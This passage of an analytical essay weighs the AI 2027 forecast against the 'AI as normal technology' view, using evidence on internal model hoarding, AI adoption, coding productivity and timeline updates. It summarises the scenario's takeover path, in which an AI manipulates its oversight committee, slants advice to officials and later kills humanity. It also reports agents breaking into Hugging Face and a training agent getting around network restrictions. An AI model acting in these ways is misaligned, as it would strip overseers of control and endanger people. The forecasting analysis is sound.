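These waits are mostly shorter than the six months OpenAI kept GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. They are also much shorter than OpenBrain's in *AI 2027*. But OpenBrain doesn't withhold a model until January 2027, so short waits in 2026 don't contradict the story.

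### What a company can do with a model it keeps

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research describes two dangers that start with a company using AI internally to do its research. A model doing this research could have the wrong goals and influence the systems that come after it. Or a small group could use internal models to gain a great deal of power without anyone outside noticing. Apollo acknowledges that very little is known publicly about how companies use their models internally, and calls these internal models the AI systems that outside researchers understand least.

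According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies configure their internal models differently from the ones they sell, give them privileged access, and use them for high-stakes work. A model that a customer rents might refuse certain requests and see only the customer's files. A lab's own researchers can use a version with fewer restrictions, let it work on the company's code, and ask it to help train the next model. Companies often fix a model's bad behavior after customers complain in public, but outsiders can't complain about a model they have never used. Most legal duties also begin only when a company releases a model.

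Even a lab that sells its best model can keep a large advantage over its customers, because it has far more compute to run the model on. Mowshowitz quotes an offhand guess by Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. Suppose a lab sells its newest model as soon as it is finished but uses most of its chips to run 100,000 copies for its own research. A university could rent the same model but afford perhaps ten copies. The lab would still have most of the advantage over the university that it would get from keeping the model to itself. A rival with its own large stock of chips is in a much better position, so releasing models quickly does more to keep the leading companies close together than to help everyone else.

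### Three motives that look alike

Safety concerns, commercial advantage and a shortage of chips can all cause a company to keep a model from the public. These reasons affect the company's lead differently, and how it treats its own staff can help outsiders tell them apart.

OpenAI distinguishes between two safety risks, malicious people misusing Astra and the model itself taking actions nobody authorized. It points out that the second can also happen during internal development. If a company worries only about misuse, it can keep the model from customers and still use it in its own research, which widens its lead just as deliberate hoarding would. If it also worries about the model's own behavior, it should restrict its staff's access too, which slows its research.

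After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused some training for two weeks and then held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until August 28. In September, after an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions, OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the agent wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra. These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's safety concerns were real, because a company that only wanted to keep its research going while its customers waited would have had no reason to pause.

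The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants its development to be safe whether or not a model leaves the company, "but when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar" (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). A higher bar for customers makes sense, since there are millions of them and the company can't supervise them. It also means a model can be too unreliable to sell but acceptable for in-house research. If OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6.1 Astra between September and November, they had help that rivals and customers couldn't buy, even if nobody intended that.

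The restrictions on what companies do sell also look like safety measures. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly restrict hacking and biology, not the ability to write and debug training code, which a rival would most want. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, a first for one of its publicly available models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It increased its monitoring and put the model on sale the same day, at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends. In *AI 2027*, a model's usefulness for research is the reason to withhold it, but OpenAI released Astra despite having that reason.

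None of the reasons reported for these cases is commercial advantage. This is weak evidence that it played no part, because a company can more comfortably say that its model is too dangerous to sell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch story relayed by Machine Herald (2026), a minor news site. OpenAI then restricted its own GPT-5.5-Cyber to people who defend critical systems. If Altman was right about Anthropic, the restriction was meant to make customers want the model more, rather than to keep it for research.

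The clearest sign of a commercial motive for secrecy is Anthropic's redactions in METR's report, which it made partly for commercial reasons. They suggest that it thinks rivals would gain a lot from learning its methods. It still sells the models those methods produce, presumably because customers who use Fable 5.2 don't learn how Anthropic trained it. Rivals could use Fable to speed up their own research, though, so Anthropic must think either that this loss is small or that the revenue is worth more.

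There is little evidence on whether a shortage of chips leads labs to hold back their best models. Claw Times, a small site that relays a *Wall Street Journal* report at third hand, says the White House opposed wider access to Mythos partly because more demand would strain the government's own use of it. If so, a shortage of compute did limit who could use a strong model, but at the government's request. Price cuts are some evidence against a shortage. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra did, and Anthropic also cut its price with Fable 5.2. A company short of chips would be more likely to raise prices, although a more efficient model can be cheaper to run even during a shortage. OpenAI also sells GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores within half a point of Astra on one coding test for about a fifth of the cost. A company short of chips could serve most customers with a small model like this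 and keep the large one for itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini.

Governments can also keep a model from the public against a company's wishes. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reports that government directives forced earlier Fable and Mythos models off the market. If a government forbids sales but lets the company keep using the model, the company gains the same advantage as if it had chosen not to sell.

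*AI 2027* requires the leading lab's researchers to have a much better model than everyone else for months at a time, whatever the reason. A plan to stay ahead, a stricter standard for customers than for staff, or an order from the White House would each produce that gap, but safety rules that apply equally inside and outside the company would not.

### Why companies have kept selling

AI companies need revenue to pay for chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had data for. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year.

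Growth that fast makes it expensive to hold a model back. Revenue that grows tenfold in a year slightly more than doubles every four months. If Anthropic kept its best new model to itself for four months and this stopped its revenue from growing, that revenue would end up at less than half of what it would otherwise have been. This is an extreme case, because customers would keep buying more of the older models. But a company would need a large gain in research speed to justify even part of that loss. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says this could be the largest such sale ever. New shareholders will probably want to see revenue.

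Companies have also released models often. Between September 3 and November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, or about one model every eleven days. Anthropic released a new Fable and Mythos on September 1 and again on November 9. In late November, Mowshowitz reported that early users of Google's Gemini Neon were remarkably positive, and one said it had solved problems that Fable 5.2 couldn't.

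Because of this competition, a lead usually doesn't last long. Epoch AI has counted 17 changes in which model leads, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change hands three or four times while a company held back its best model for six months. Unlike OpenBrain, a company with a seven-week lead would lose customers long before its research advantage could build up.

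Open-weight models also make it less worthwhile to withhold a model for long. The best of them are about four months behind the best closed models, so a company that waits much longer than that is keeping its model from people who can soon download something similar. Rivals can also run open-weight models without restrictions, in secret and on their own chips, to help with their research. To benefit from hoarding, a lab would have to stay well ahead of what anyone can download, and a lead of four months of ordinary progress may be too small to matter.

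### Whether public scores can show the gap

Epoch's figures come from models that outsiders can test. Public rankings show which company has released the best model and leave out any stronger model kept in-house. If one lab always had a model six months ahead of everyone else's but sold only models good enough to match its competitors', the public lead could still change hands every seven weeks, as it has. *AI 2027* describes such a company.

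The lag of open-weight models has the same problem, because it is measured against the best model on sale. If open-weight models are four months behind that model, and the best unreleased model is six to fourteen weeks ahead of it, as Model 3 was, then open-weight models are about five to seven months behind the best unreleased model. If the best unreleased model is further ahead than Model 3 was, the lag is longer.

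Once a model is on sale, outsiders can work out how long the company held it if they know when it finished training. The dates for Model 3 give a wait of six to fourteen weeks. This doesn't work for models that never go on sale. A company can publish scores for its unreleased models, as Anthropic did with CoBench, but nobody else can run the test or the model. In November, OpenAI published figures showing how well successive models had learned to predict text in the first stage of training, and asked other companies to do the same so that everyone could see how quickly each was moving. Requiring companies to publish such figures for models still in development would make it harder to hide a large lead, although the figures wouldn't reflect improvements made in later stages of training.

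The best evidence so far comes from METR, because it saw the internal scores. Including Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the measured speed-up only slightly, which suggests that they were ahead of the public models by somewhat more than the old trend would predict, but not by years. METR looked only at Anthropic, which chose to give it access, and a company hiding a large lead would have refused.

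### How a withheld model widens a lead

A lead grows only if the leader moves faster than its rivals, and keeping a model private helps only as far as the model speeds up research. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader starts four months ahead, measured in progress at the ordinary pace without AI help. Over the next year, its AI lets it work at twice that pace, while its rival works at 1.5 times that pace. The leader makes 24 months of ordinary progress and the rival makes 18, so the lead grows from 4 months to 10. At its own pace, the rival would need 10 ÷ 1.5, or just under seven months, to reach where the leader is at the end of that year.

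| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Lead at the start | Lead after a year | Time the rival needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2× | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2× | 1.5× | 4 months | 10 months | Just under 7 months |
| 4× | 2× | 4 months | 28 months | 14 months |

In the last row, the leader moves only twice as fast as its rival, but after a year it is more than two years of ordinary progress ahead. In the first row, the rival has equally good AI and can cover the same lead in half the time it would have needed without AI.

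The example assumes that the rival has no access all year to a model as good as the leader's. With the release delays of 2026, the gain would be smaller. If the leader keeps a model to itself for three months, and works at 2 times the ordinary pace while its rival works at 1.5, it gains 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 months. If the rival then rents the model and matches the leader's pace, the lead stops growing until the leader has a still better model in-house. A leader that always has a better model ready would keep gaining 1.5 months every quarter, or the six months a year shown in the table.

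There is almost no public evidence of how much better a withheld model is for research than the one on sale. The informal polls of Anthropic's staff compare the newest internal model with Mythos 5, but Anthropic began selling a better model in September. If Model 4 speeds up research only a little more than Fable 5.2 does, withholding it gives Anthropic very little advantage over its rivals.

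## How fast AI spreads through the economy, and whether the leading lab needs it to

By late 2026 the models on sale were very capable, yet most American firms still reported using no AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such a gap because organizations change more slowly than models do. The gap would count against *AI 2027* only if a lab needed widespread use of its models to become powerful. In *AI 2027*, the lab's AI gains much of its influence before ordinary businesses can buy it.

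### Firms, workers and weekly users

The most regular count of American firms that use AI comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks with a nationally representative sample of employers. On November 17, 2025, the bureau widened its question from whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in any business function, which could include marketing or bookkeeping. More firms say yes to the wider question, and Dror Poleg, who charts the survey, warns against reading the jump as growth in AI use.

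Adoption has grown under both wordings. Under the old one, the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Under the new one, it rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, a rate of about seven percentage points a year. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI about four years later. This is only a rough guide, because new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

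Firms' plans don't suggest a sudden surge. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December 2025 to May 2026 expected to use AI within six months. Firms' forecasts used to be too optimistic. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their forecasts have since become more accurate. In late 2025, over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed, a trade news site that summarized a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper.

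The share of firms using AI is much lower than the share of people using it, partly because the main Census figure counts a corner shop the same as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms employed 32% of workers. By August 2026, *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* put the share at roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest. In a separate survey that Allen cites, about 41% of people said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Weighting firms by employment closes about 60% of the gap between 18% and 41%. The rest may come from employees who use a chatbot on their own, and from differences between the surveys.

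ChatGPT's weekly user count is an even looser measure of adoption, since it includes anyone who asks the chatbot for one recipe that week. A person can try a chatbot in a minute, and a wrong answer usually affects no one else. A firm may have to sign a contract, protect its customers' data, train its staff and accept liability for mistakes. Consumer use can therefore rise very quickly without much change in how companies work.

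Using AI also doesn't guarantee a profit from it. In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, 40% of large firms were scaling up their use of AI agents, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. AI may save a firm money without raising its profit, because a firm whose competitors use the same tools may have to pass its savings on to customers. The survey also relies on firms' own reports, and it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other influences on profit.

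The labs' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. Todd estimated that the leading companies' combined revenue was growing eightfold a year in 2026, a rate that would quadruple it in eight months. The share of American firms using AI rose by only about a fifth over a similar period. Most of the new revenue must therefore have come from existing customers spending more, from consumers or from buyers abroad. A lab can evidently raise a great deal of money for chips while most firms still don't use AI.

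### What happened when software developers adopted AI

Software is a good test of whether heavy use of AI raises output. AI is strongest at coding, few regulations stand in the way, and many developers adopted coding agents within months of their release. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, examined 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main site where developers store and share code, and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents. In June, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reported that agents were "already ubiquitous" in a sample of newly created projects. Adoption took much less than a decade, so if AI is slow to change the software industry, the delay must come after adoption.

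In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that much of the gain from AI tools disappears between writing code and shipping it. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives their estimates for developers who used every generation of tool, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work unsupervised.

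| What they counted | Output with AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (packaged versions) | 1.3× |

Developers often adopt a new tool just as they are about to work harder anyway, which could exaggerate these gains. To check, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a tool that doesn't use AI. Their commits settled about 23% higher than before, compared with about 109% for developers who started working alongside AI agents. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the increase in coding but not most of it.

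Between writing code and releasing it, people have to review the changes, combine them and decide that the product is ready. The extra code helps only as far as it can substitute for this human effort. Demirer and colleagues describe the gain at the next stage, with human effort held fixed, as

gain = [θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where A is the factor by which AI multiplies the code and θ (theta) measures how heavily the next stage relies on code as opposed to human effort. The exponent ρ (rho) depends on how easily one can replace the other. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, 0.25, makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, tripling the code raises output at the next stage by 24%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. In practice developers would spend less time coding and more time reviewing, so the real limit is probably looser.

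Users are another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that more new applications have appeared in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores since mid-2025, with little change on SourceForge, an older site for free software. In all four places, total use of new applications in their first three months was no higher than before. The new applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which is what most software engineers work on, so it may miss some of AI's benefit.

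### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers some of that private work. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. The company did not limit how much AI its engineers could use, so the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

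The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they kept using it. The new pull requests were larger, and working more days explained at most a fifth of the increase. Junior and senior engineers gained similar amounts, but most of the gains came in newer projects, with little change in old ones. A bank or an airline with decades-old software might therefore gain less than a start-up.

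The extra code still had to be reviewed. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting. Automated review soon covered more of the work than people did. He and his colleagues found no rise in the number of changes that developers later had to undo or fix, which suggests that quality held up, at least in the short run.

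The two studies don't settle how much of the gain comes from practice rather than better models. At the company, each developer's gains grew with accumulated use, but He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of successive models. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rising gains among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mainly to better models, because the gains were stable for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If practice matters most, every new group of workers will need months to catch up, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but if the model matters most, customers could get a large improvement within weeks of a release.

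### Why software engineers still have jobs

AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026) divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing it and answering for the result. AI has compressed the writing stage. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models alone to do the same to the other two, because someone has to understand what users need and take responsibility when a product fails. If a company can hand a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move on to harder decisions.

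They cite the GitHub study as evidence, pairing an eightfold increase in code with 30% more releases. But the eightfold increase is for agents that work alongside developers, which raised releases by only 20%. The 30% figure is for all the tools together, which raised the amount of code about seventeenfold. The correct figure of 20% supports their argument slightly better.

They also argue that writing code was never the bottleneck, citing research that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time on it, depending on the study. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, developers would get between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much done. A 2.6-fold gain would be very large for any industry, so their conclusion depends heavily on which study is most accurate.

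The evidence on jobs supports them more clearly. In a study by Federal Reserve economists that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, employment of software engineers was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. New York State lets companies mark AI as a cause when they report mass layoffs. By late May 2026 only one had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. But companies might avoid naming AI, and layoff notices don't show jobs cut by hiring fewer people.

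Both studies ended before the newest models came out, so their results may not hold for those models. The GitHub study measured developers' work until December 2025, about a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The company study ended in April 2026, months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Newer AI could also help at a different stage of development. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a tool that works close to the release keeps more of its gain than one that only writes code. AI that reviewed and tested code reliably would therefore help more than AI that wrote it faster.

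Better models won't necessarily give users more time to try new applications, though, and more recent data don't resolve the question. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that by October 2026, GitHub held about 1.1 million public files with one common name for coding-agent instruction files and about 870,000 with another. Public coding activity had also risen, but according to the paper, this doesn't establish how much more usable software developers had produced or whether agents caused the rise.

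### How the lab's AI gains power in AI 2027

In the race ending of AI 2027, an AI goes from a company's data center to control of the world in less than three years. The steps are mostly political:

1. In November 2027, OpenBrain starts using 400,000 copies of Agent-5 internally. Agent-5 can read the company's messages and knows what evidence would reassure the committee overseeing it. The committee gives it more autonomy.
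2. By December, Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5. Most talk to it for hours a day. It slants its advice and trades favors to get its way.
3. By mid-2028, OpenBrain has released Agent-5 to the public. Many people lose their jobs, but the government, on Agent-5's advice, compensates them generously.
4. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same case about America in Beijing. Commanders overcome their discomfort and take people out of the loop.
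5. Both governments create special economic zones without the usual red tape. Workers there build factories to Agent-5's designs, following instructions on their phones. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange for a joint successor to replace them, supposedly to keep the peace. The following year it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, since it no longer needs people.

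Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Hacking plays a smaller part than lobbying, though Agent-5 could attack Chinese computers without leaving traces, and its predecessor already runs OpenBrain's security. Agent-5 decides against an open coup because people could probably still switch it off.

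### Capability and permission

Narayanan and Kapoor answer by distinguishing an AI system's capability from its power. They argue that people control a system's access to money, weapons and factories, and can refuse, limit or withdraw that access. Companies also have reasons to be careful, because they are liable for mistakes and may lose customers. On this view, however quickly AI gains abilities, it gains power gradually and only where people have come to trust it.

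In their essay on software engineers, Narayanan and Kapoor add that people can insist on human control even where a machine could do the work alone. They want societies to do so through law, policy and shared norms, which they consider more resilient than trying to slow AI development. They expect engineers to become something like crane operators, controlling the AI that does the heavy lifting.

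The two sides agree more than they seem to, because in AI 2027, too, Agent-5 gets most of its power from people who give it power. They disagree about how many people have to agree and how carefully those people decide. The evidence for slow diffusion comes from thousands of hospitals, firms and courts, each deciding for itself. In AI 2027, a committee, a president and some generals make the important decisions. A few frightened people can act much faster than an entire economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis.

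It also matters whether people keep checking an AI that seems to work well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that stories about agents deleting companies' databases make the news because such carelessness is unusual, though they acknowledge that nobody has good data on how often people use AI for high-stakes tasks with poor supervision. Worryingly, engineers at the company He and colleagues studied checked less as the volume of code rose, and nothing obviously went wrong. In AI 2027, the committee comes to trust Agent-5 in much the same way. But a bad change to business software is usually easy to reverse, and a general would presumably want more evidence before giving an AI control of a weapon.

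### Whether each route would work

Officials could come to rely on AI advice quickly. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department signs larger contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow its use of the models. A year later, senior officials can't imagine working without Agent-5. These developments are largely consistent, because an official needs only a screen to get advice, while a weapons system needs testing, contracts and trained operators. The story is weaker on the step from advising commanders to controlling weapons, which it explains by fear of China.

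Lobbying would be harder if several labs had equally good AI. In *AI 2027*, officials who doubt Agent-5 have no comparable American system to consult. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges that by early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, and its scenario gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind. Officials could then compare the advice of different systems and drop one without losing access to the others. But competition might also make matters worse if companies gave their AIs more freedom in order to keep up with each other.

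Hacking is the best counterexample to the claim that people control what AI can do, because a hacker takes access without permission. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But people noticed, and breaking into a company's computers is still far from running its business. A much more capable model might avoid detection, especially if the lab kept it private and defenders had nothing comparable. Hacking could therefore give a lab's AI some power even if no one adopted it, but probably not enough to build factories.

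The robot factories are the part of the story that depends most on the wider economy. Kokotajlo and his co-authors point out that a car factory today takes less than a year to produce about its own weight in cars, and suggest that a fully robotic economy might be able to copy itself at a similar speed. In their story, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32 times. An economy that used to double every 20 years would double about every seven and a half months.

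Even at that rate, the zones would grow only about fivefold between mid-2028 and early 2030, so they would have to start at about a fifth of the human economy's size to match it by then. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks, which would reduce the necessary starting size, but the first robots would still have to come from factories that people had built.

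*AI 2027* forecasts that governments will convert existing factories, as countries did in World War II, when car factories started making planes and tanks. That precedent supports the forecast because it shows that a government can reorganize industry in a few years when it feels threatened. The history of electrification in peacetime may be a poor guide to such a case. But the engineers of the 1940s already knew how to build a tank, while Agent-5 would be producing new designs in new kinds of factories. If it had to learn from mistakes on the factory floor, each new design would take time, however clever Agent-5 was.

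The lab in *AI 2027* needs customers early on to pay for its chips, and the wider economy at the end to build its robots. In between, it mainly needs its own researchers and a few officials. If that middle period goes as *AI 2027* describes, the government could order the last stage of adoption instead of waiting for each business to decide.

### What the adoption figures reveal about the lab

Most adoption figures don't favor either forecast. In the joint statement of November 2025, both camps expected industries to hand over tasks slowly until strong AGI exists. *AI 2027* also describes a fairly ordinary late 2026. AI has taken some jobs and created others, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, but people who can manage teams of AI agents are doing very well. A rise from 18% to 22% in the share of firms using AI and McKinsey's flat figure for profits are both consistent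 with that scenario, so neither is evidence against *AI 2027*.

The software studies matter more, because a lab also writes code and then needs people to decide what to do with it. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before, while METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast. Inside the lab too, results seem to grow much less than the amount of code. If that continues, a private model that only writes more code will add less and less to the lab's lead. If a new model can also choose experiments and judge their results, the lab could speed up sharply while other businesses still waited for people to approve the work.

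Revenue also matters, because a lab has to buy chips. Eightfold revenue growth suggests that slow adoption by ordinary firms won't leave the leading companies short of money as long as they keep selling competitive models.

The most useful figures would show how much authority people give AI systems and how often they check the results, particularly in governments and armed forces. The share of firms that used AI in the past two weeks is a poor substitute, because a firm that asked a chatbot to tidy an email counts the same as one that let an agent run its payments.

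## How the forecasts have fared, and what evidence would tell them apart

By early 2026, enough of the dates in *AI 2027* had passed for its authors to check the scenario against events. Narayanan and Kapoor gave few dates, so nobody can grade their forecast in the same way, but some of their claims are specific enough that evidence could prove them wrong.

### How the authors graded their own scenario

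In February, the AI Futures Project published its first grades of AI 2027, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo converted each numerical prediction for 2025 into a pace, where 100% means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast. Their averages across categories of prediction fell between 58% and 66%, which they summarized as roughly 65%. They thought most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

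The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, six months after the scenario was published in April. The scenario had valuations of that size in June, after two months, so the actual pace was a third of the predicted one. The scenario also had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%.

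The overall grade depends on the averaging method. When the authors averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, though they consider this a worse indicator. As an invented example, suppose four predictions about chips are exactly on pace and one about research speed is at 20%. The average over the five predictions is 84%, but the average over the two categories is 60%.

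The result also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% task horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they printed with the scenario, which contained an error.

In the story, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in chips and staff to slow, and after adjusting for that they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. In July they added a note that, based on new data, the pace was "more like 75%".

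### What a pace can't capture

Uplift, the forecasters' term for how much AI speeds up the work of the people who use it, matters most for a lab pulling ahead, and it had one of the worst grades. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of that year was only about where the scenario had started. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts noted that uplift stood at just 17% of the prediction, and that the overall 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. Someone who appears to be one of the scenario's authors replied there that the labs' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure how fast a lab's own research goes.

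Many of AI 2027's successful predictions for 2025 also fit the view that AI will spread slowly. In the scenario, companies advertise agents as personal assistants that few people use, and the agents are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. Lifland and Kokotajlo count the slow uptake of assistants as a correct prediction, but Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted it too. The grades so far don't cover hoarding, because OpenBrain doesn't hold back a model until January 2027.

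*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August the team thought reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, because the team had removed expired predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slower than predicted. The team also considered the story's account of mid-2026 less accurate, and had seen no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects.

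A single measure of pace can't capture an error like that. In *AI 2027*, China's national effort leads to the theft of Agent-2, which leaves OpenBrain little room to slow down. If no such effort exists, events may take a different course from the one in the scenario, rather than the same course more slowly.

### How the authors' dates moved

The authors moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. The milestones in the table differ, so the clearest comparisons are between rows with the same milestone.

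| When they gave it | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
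| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project had started to bring its forecast dates forward by April 2026. By August it was using three methods to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The methods extrapolated trends in METR's task horizons, the labs' revenue and coding uplift.

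For the uplift method, Kokotajlo guessed that AI made engineers at the leading companies twice as fast in August 2026, that the excess of this multiple over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, until May 2028. If it doubles every three and a half months instead, the date is November 2027. If it doubles every five months but engineers were only 1.04 times as fast in August 2026, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, the date is the spring of 2030.

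The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging, but the same few people had chosen the settings for all three. The ranges were also very wide. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic changed their minds. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They say that if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story.

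They tried several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

- Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate for November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

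The agreement is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of these methods rely on data from one company.

### How METR's figures become 1.7

METR judged that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7. Splitting the speed-up by multiplication gives the same answer, since 2^0.8 is also about 1.7.

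METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3. If AI still accounted for 80% of it, the speed-up from AI would be 1.2 or 2.1. If AI accounted for half of a twofold total speed-up, the speed-up from AI would be 1.3.

The five-month lead also depends on how the speed-up is converted into the story's multipliers, which cover only algorithmic progress. The story assumes that algorithms supply half of progress, which would turn 1.7 into about 2.3, still short of the 3 that OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. METR's estimate is for October 2026, so on this conversion the real speed-up would be less than three months ahead of the story, and might only be on schedule. With or without this conversion, uplift has gone from far behind the story to matching or beating it within a year.

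That change is surprising, because in August the settings of Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. The team looked for what had gone wrong in its model and reached no firm conclusion. The measurement may also be too high. METR accepts that the total speed-up could be just 1.3, so someone who trusted the August model should have moved only partway toward the new measurement.

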